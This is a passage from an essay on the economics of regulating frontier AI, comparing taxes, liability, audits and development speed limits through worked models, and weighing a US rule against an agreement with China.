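Regulators learn about models mostly from documents the labs write. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California law and also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a company can evidently give the state one document and work from another.

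### Fixing one problem at a time

A regulator that can't solve every problem can make things worse by solving the ones it can, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956. The best outcome for an economy requires several conditions to hold at once, and economists call each failure of a condition a distortion. According to their theory of the second best, if one distortion has to stay, removing the others is no longer generally the best policy. It may help or do harm, and a regulator can't tell which by counting the distortions that remain.

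Suppose a single lab sells access to an AI model. At a price of p, customers buy 10 − p units. Each unit costs the lab 2 to provide and causes an expected 4 of harm to other people. The market has two distortions, because the lab has a monopoly and ignores the harm. The lab makes the most profit by charging 6 and selling 4 units. By coincidence, four units is also the best number for society, since a unit is worth providing only to a customer who values it at 6 or more.

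A competition authority could break up the monopoly, which would lower the price to 2. A safety regulator could tax each unit 4, which equals the harm it does. The table gives the number of units sold and the net benefit to society, which is the units' value to customers minus the cost of providing them and the harm they do.

| | No tax | Tax of 4 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Monopoly** | 4 units, net benefit 8 | 2 units, net benefit 6 |
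| **Competition** | 8 units, net benefit 0 | 4 units, net benefit 8 |

With these numbers, either reform alone makes society worse off, but with different numbers, one reform might be enough. For example, if each unit caused 8 in harm, a tax of 8 would be an improvement even with the monopoly in place.

Transparency rules can fail in the same way. When a small advantage is likely to decide a race, labs can take more risks once they know each other's capabilities. A law requiring them to publish their capabilities would then end the secrecy but increase the risk for as long as the race continued.

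A government that can't stop a race might try to change what the labs pay for computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a lab doubles both, its odds of not causing a disaster are multiplied by

2^(α − θβ)

where α measures how much safety improves with more computing power, β does the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder a stronger model is to make safe. Take α = β = 0.5 and a lab that is 90 percent likely to avoid a disaster. With θ = 1.5, doubling both lowers that figure to about 88 percent. With θ = 0.5, it raises it to about 91 percent. A tax on chips, which makes labs buy less, therefore improves safety only if θ is above α/β, which is 1 here. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety scales with computing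 power than on how performance does, so a government can't be confident which case it is in.

Subsidising the more careful lab can also backfire. In Jensen and colleagues' calculations, a subsidy often makes a disaster more likely when the lab is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals. A large enough subsidy to one lab makes a disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because rivals can hardly compete and the lab can concentrate on safety. The government would therefore have to create a near-monopoly or leave the market alone.

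### When a rule does more good than harm

Even a rule that covers every lab can be a mistake if the danger is small. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, show this with the race game that researchers later tried on people. Unsafe companies work s times as fast as safe ones, but each loses everything with probability p. The researchers first consider a short race in which the final prize matters far more than income along the way. Two safe companies get half the prize each. Two unsafe companies also share it, but they finish s times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so each gets 0.5 × s × (1 − p) over the same period. Safety is better for the two of them if

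p > 1 − 1/s

Without a rule, the more successful strategy in the model spreads. Safety spreads only if it earns more than unsafe development against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe company gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe company gets the whole prize against a safe rival. The condition for safety to spread gives a second boundary, 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, the two boundaries are 33 and 78 percent.

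| Chance of a setback | Payoff of each of two safe companies | Payoff of each of two unsafe companies | Choice without a rule | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | Unsafe | Payoffs fall by a sixth |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 | Unsafe | Payoffs rise by two thirds |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.075 | Safe | None |

Han and colleagues call the range below the first boundary the innovation zone, because a rule there would reduce useful innovation. Regulation makes the companies better off only in the middle range, the dilemma zone. If the prize is far off, companies can be too careful, and encouraging them to take risks would raise their payoffs.

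A risk below 33 percent can still matter to regulators, because the payoffs cover only the companies in the race. Han and colleagues find the same zones when a setback also hurts rivals, but that version still leaves out harm to people outside the race, and protecting them is the main reason to regulate AI. The boundary also depends on how much faster unsafe work is. If it is only 10 percent faster, safety is better for the companies themselves once the risk passes 9 percent.

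Making a lab pay for the harm it causes is an alternative to telling it what to do. Choi and colleagues work out how much it should pay. Their Toulouse working paper is about when to deploy AI: two firms each decide whether to do so in the first or second of two periods, and can withdraw a technology that turns out to be unsafe. For a firm without rivals, private and social incentives match if

(harm to society − liability) / liability = customers' gain / profit

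If a release earns the firm 50, gives customers 30 and could cause 1,000 in harm, the right liability is 625. The firm then bears 62.5 percent of the harm, the same as its share of the benefit. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would bear all the harm and receive only part of the benefit. But a firm worth 50 can't pay 625, which is a serious weakness of liability for catastrophes. With two firms, this liability isn't enough, because each may still deploy early to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues think governments may have few ways to reduce the advantage of deploying first, and that direct rules such as the EU's AI Act may be justified when governments can't reduce it.

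### Going slowly in order to learn

A speed limit may be useful even when developers aren't racing each other. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that may turn out to be disastrous. Some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back. People don't know whether a disaster is coming, but become less worried with every year that passes without one.

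Suppose a sector produces 1 a year with the old technology and 1.2 with the new one. After a disaster, the new technology would do a net 1.2 of damage a year, and the sector would have a 50 percent chance of being stuck with it. If the old technology grows by 1 percent a year, the new one and its damage grow by 3 percent, and society discounts the future at 5 percent, being stuck costs

1 / (0.05 − 0.01) + 1.2 / (0.05 − 0.03) = 25 + 60 = 85

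Suppose a disaster is coming with probability μ and, if so, arrives at a rate of 20 percent a year. Switching then has an expected loss of μ × 0.2 × 0.5 × 85 = 8.5μ a year and gains an extra 0.2, so the sector should switch once μ is below 2.4 percent. A sector where the net damage would be a tenth as large can switch at 6.5 percent. The safest sectors therefore switch first, and the others follow as confidence grows that no disaster is coming.

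If the new technology grew by 4 percent a year instead of 3, the 2.4 percent threshold would fall to 1.4. Faster growth calls for more caution here because the potential damage grows with the technology, while a short delay gives up only a small share of the very large future benefits. The technology's growing advantage favors faster adoption, but Acemoglu and Lensman show that from some date onwards, faster growth means slower adoption.

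Ideally, a regulator would regulate each sector according to the damage it could suffer. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a uniform rule generally can't achieve the best outcome, although banning the most dangerous uses until the risk is low still helps. A speed limit on frontier research is a uniform rule because it delays better models for drug discovery as much as better models for hacking.

In this model people learn just by waiting. If they mostly learn about a technology by using it, they learn much less from delay. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning, and for a regulator who knows less than the firm. They find that the best policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. No other policy does better in the worst case, whatever the firm knows. Of the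 policies that do this well in the worst case, it is also the only one that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway.

The firm in this model is more willing than society to take risks, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. If it stays below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and the regulator should welcome its caution. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the firm knows. But the model has only one firm. If there were several, one might stay below the cap because it was short of chips, and a cap that binds only some firms could shift business to the others.

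### Audits or a speed limit

Neither Illinois's SB 315 nor the EU's AI Act limits the speed of AI development. SB 315 relies on mandatory audits. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. A lab that could gain a fifth of the market by breaking the rules might decide the fine is worth paying, though the Commission can also act against the model itself.

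Amodei's essay of November 2026 proposes a federal law with both audits and a speed limit. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describe its five principles in more detail. Labs would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and the regulator could block a dangerous one. Independent evaluators would work inside the labs. Labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable successors. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

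A qualified agency could extend the waiting period, which makes it partly adaptive in Koh and Sanguanmoo's sense. Amodei also wants companies that comply with the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Audits and waiting periods reduce risk in different ways. Suppose a lab trains three generations of models a year, and each has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that would cause a disaster. An audit that catches half of these flaws lowers the chance to 5 percent, if someone can stop the flawed model. If all progress stopped for 60 days for each generation, the lab would have time for only two generations a year.

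| | Risk over one year | Risk by the end of the third generation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27% | 27% |
| Audits that catch half the flaws | 14% | 14% |
| Wait, with the extra time wasted | 19% | 27% |
| Wait, with the extra time cutting the risk per model to 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Both, with the wait used well | 8% | 12% |

Waiting only postpones the danger, because the third generation still arrives. It reduces the total risk only if people use the time. Audits reduce the risk more in this example, but that depends on how many flaws they catch. If they caught only a tenth, the risk by the third generation would be 25 percent, higher than with a well-used wait. Auditors are likely to miss kinds of failure that nobody has seen before, and extra time for research is more useful against those.

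Audits also leave labs free to speed up. If audited labs produced six generations a year instead of three, the yearly risk would return to about 26 percent. This would be an extreme case of the risk compensation in Gan's race model, where labs respond to more safety work by racing harder.

Gan (2026) suggests in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a rule may not need to slow the frontier much if it can control how a lab uses its computing power. The paper examines whether the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In its model, a regulator controls a single lab, can delay any capability by at most 12 months, and can impose only a limited loss on customers. Taking computing power from customers, mostly early in the takeoff, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without slowing the frontier.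 The best rule Gan tests that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

This result depends on customers being able to use the computing power that becomes free when capability research ends. If they couldn't, finishing early would be worth less to them, and drawing on capability research would sacrifice less value. The same is true if capability research takes more than 64 percent of a lab's computing power. Gan notes that, according to one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. More importantly, this version represents competing labs only through a deadline. A regulator who imposed the safety share on real competitors would also have to stop them from racing harder, for example with a speed limit.

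A breach of the speed limit's 60-day wait might be easier to prove than a bad audit. An evaluator with access to computing logs could tell whether a lab used the new model during that period. By contrast, thezvi doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. But labs could still argue about what counts as helping to build a successor. The speed limit therefore needs inspectors, and audits are useful groundwork for it.

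Audits also seem more likely to pass. The FRONTIER Act, which covers risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, has sponsors from both parties. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because they don't hold the White House. President Trump has already rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto.

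A weak federal law could do harm if it replaced stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties in the three areas it covers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes a Utah legislator's objection to a three-year ban of this kind, that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." At three generations of AI models a year, such a ban would last nine generations. On 19 November, one of the sponsors published a summary, but not yet the full text, of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive. Amodei also wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Such a minimum largely removes the danger of settling for audits now.

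### A national rule or an international one

An American limit on the pace of AI development would hold back the world's frontier only until a foreign lab caught up, just as one lab's pause does. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's version of this argument, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

A simple calculation gives an upper bound on how much of their lead American labs could lose by waiting. Suppose they train three generations of models a year and make no progress during each wait. Three waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 6 to 9 months a year. If Chinese labs don't slow down at all, the American lead divided by that yearly loss is the number of years until they catch up. Amodei puts the lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

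| American lead | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 16 months |

These figures are too pessimistic, partly because they include more waits than can fit into a year. If each generation takes four months of work and then two or three months of waiting, labs finish only 2 or 1.7 generations a year and lose 4 to 5.1 months to waiting. The lead then lasts between 14 months and three years.

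Labs would also keep working while they waited. By the earlier formula for Anthropic's 14-day rule, a wait sets a lab back by only half its length if the new model doubles the speed of research. Combined with the first correction, this makes the lead last between 22 months and five years, although this reduction in delay shrinks as new models speed up research more.

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would probably slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an estimate, based on release dates, that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. It adds two months because American labs keep new models to themselves for longer. American labs also have about 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs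 seem to recover about half of that by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If Chinese labs lost half a month for every month the Americans lost, the American lead would last twice as long as it would if Chinese labs didn't slow down.

ChinaTalk concludes that limiting computing power or automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. But Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, Chinese labs should fall further behind, though an American slowdown would also slow them less.

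The lead could still shrink faster than expected from these figures if Chinese labs got more chips or found a better training method. A government could watch for this and shorten the wait, since a national rule isn't permanent.

Regulators could pass an American rule now or wait for an agreement with China. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1 percent a month with no rule, 0.6 percent with an American rule and 0.3 percent with an international one, and that an agreement would take two years. The probability of a catastrophe before the agreement is then 21 percent without an American rule and 13 percent with one. Passing the American rule first would be a mistake only if it delayed the agreement by more than 32 months, or if it moved so much work to more dangerous labs abroad that the monthly risk rose.

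An American speed limit might delay an international agreement, because China has less reason to offer anything in return for a slowdown that is already happening. But it would show that inspectors can verify such a limit, and China is unlikely to accept one that the United States hasn't tried. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours starting with a domestic rule and then expanding to an international agreement, partly because slower American labs would leave Chinese ones less to copy or steal.

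Talks between the US and Chinese governments have made little progress. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the hotline, which may stop an accident from becoming a crisis but doesn't limit what anyone builds. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook".

Some people in Washington want to widen the US lead over China first and slow down later. When Qian asked them how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing to China makes people believe weak evidence that China is catching up, so no lead will ever feel safe. One way to widen the lead is to let AI improve itself faster, which is what the speed limit is meant to prevent. A government that takes this route should at least say in advance how large a lead it needs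 before it slows down.

### The case against speed limits

The most direct objection is that people lose the benefits of better AI while they wait. In the earlier Ship/Delay example, customers gained 30 from having a new model three months early, or 10 a month, so they would lose 20 to 30 if it were delayed by two or three months. If the public would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than two or three percentage points. If the public would lose only 200, the delay has to lower the probability by more than 10 to 15 points, which is a large reduction for such a short delay.

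Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a short delay gives up little of a very large future. That is true for an economy as a whole, but it doesn't help a patient who dies before a treatment arrives. The same objection applies to any safety rule that delays a medicine, and most countries accept such rules because untested medicines also kill people.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, especially if governments do it badly. They would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. The government would wait until that point before pushing labs to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. This avoids a delay that turns out to be unnecessary, but it relies on the government to recognise the danger in time.

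A second worry is that rules protect the companies that are already ahead. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that labs with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else. This is a stronger objection to audits than to a waiting period. A $10 million audit takes 2 percent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.01 percent from one that earns $100 billion. The waiting period Anthropic has adopted applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it slows the leader more than the companies catching up. Those companies would lose that advantage if Congress made every large developer wait.

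Le Pogam also asks who would control the officials with the power to stop a model. A fixed waiting period gives them less discretion than a power to block releases, because the law sets the length in advance. But Amodei's plan includes both, and an agency that could extend the wait indefinitely could use it to punish a company it disliked. A maximum wait and a right of appeal would reduce that danger.

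Other critics think a speed limit is far too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would remove the danger that a slow race still ends in disaster. But a permanent national ban makes foreign rivals harder to deal with, because the country would eventually lose any lead it has over them. A temporary speed limit only has to last until labs have made their models safer or governments have reached an agreement.
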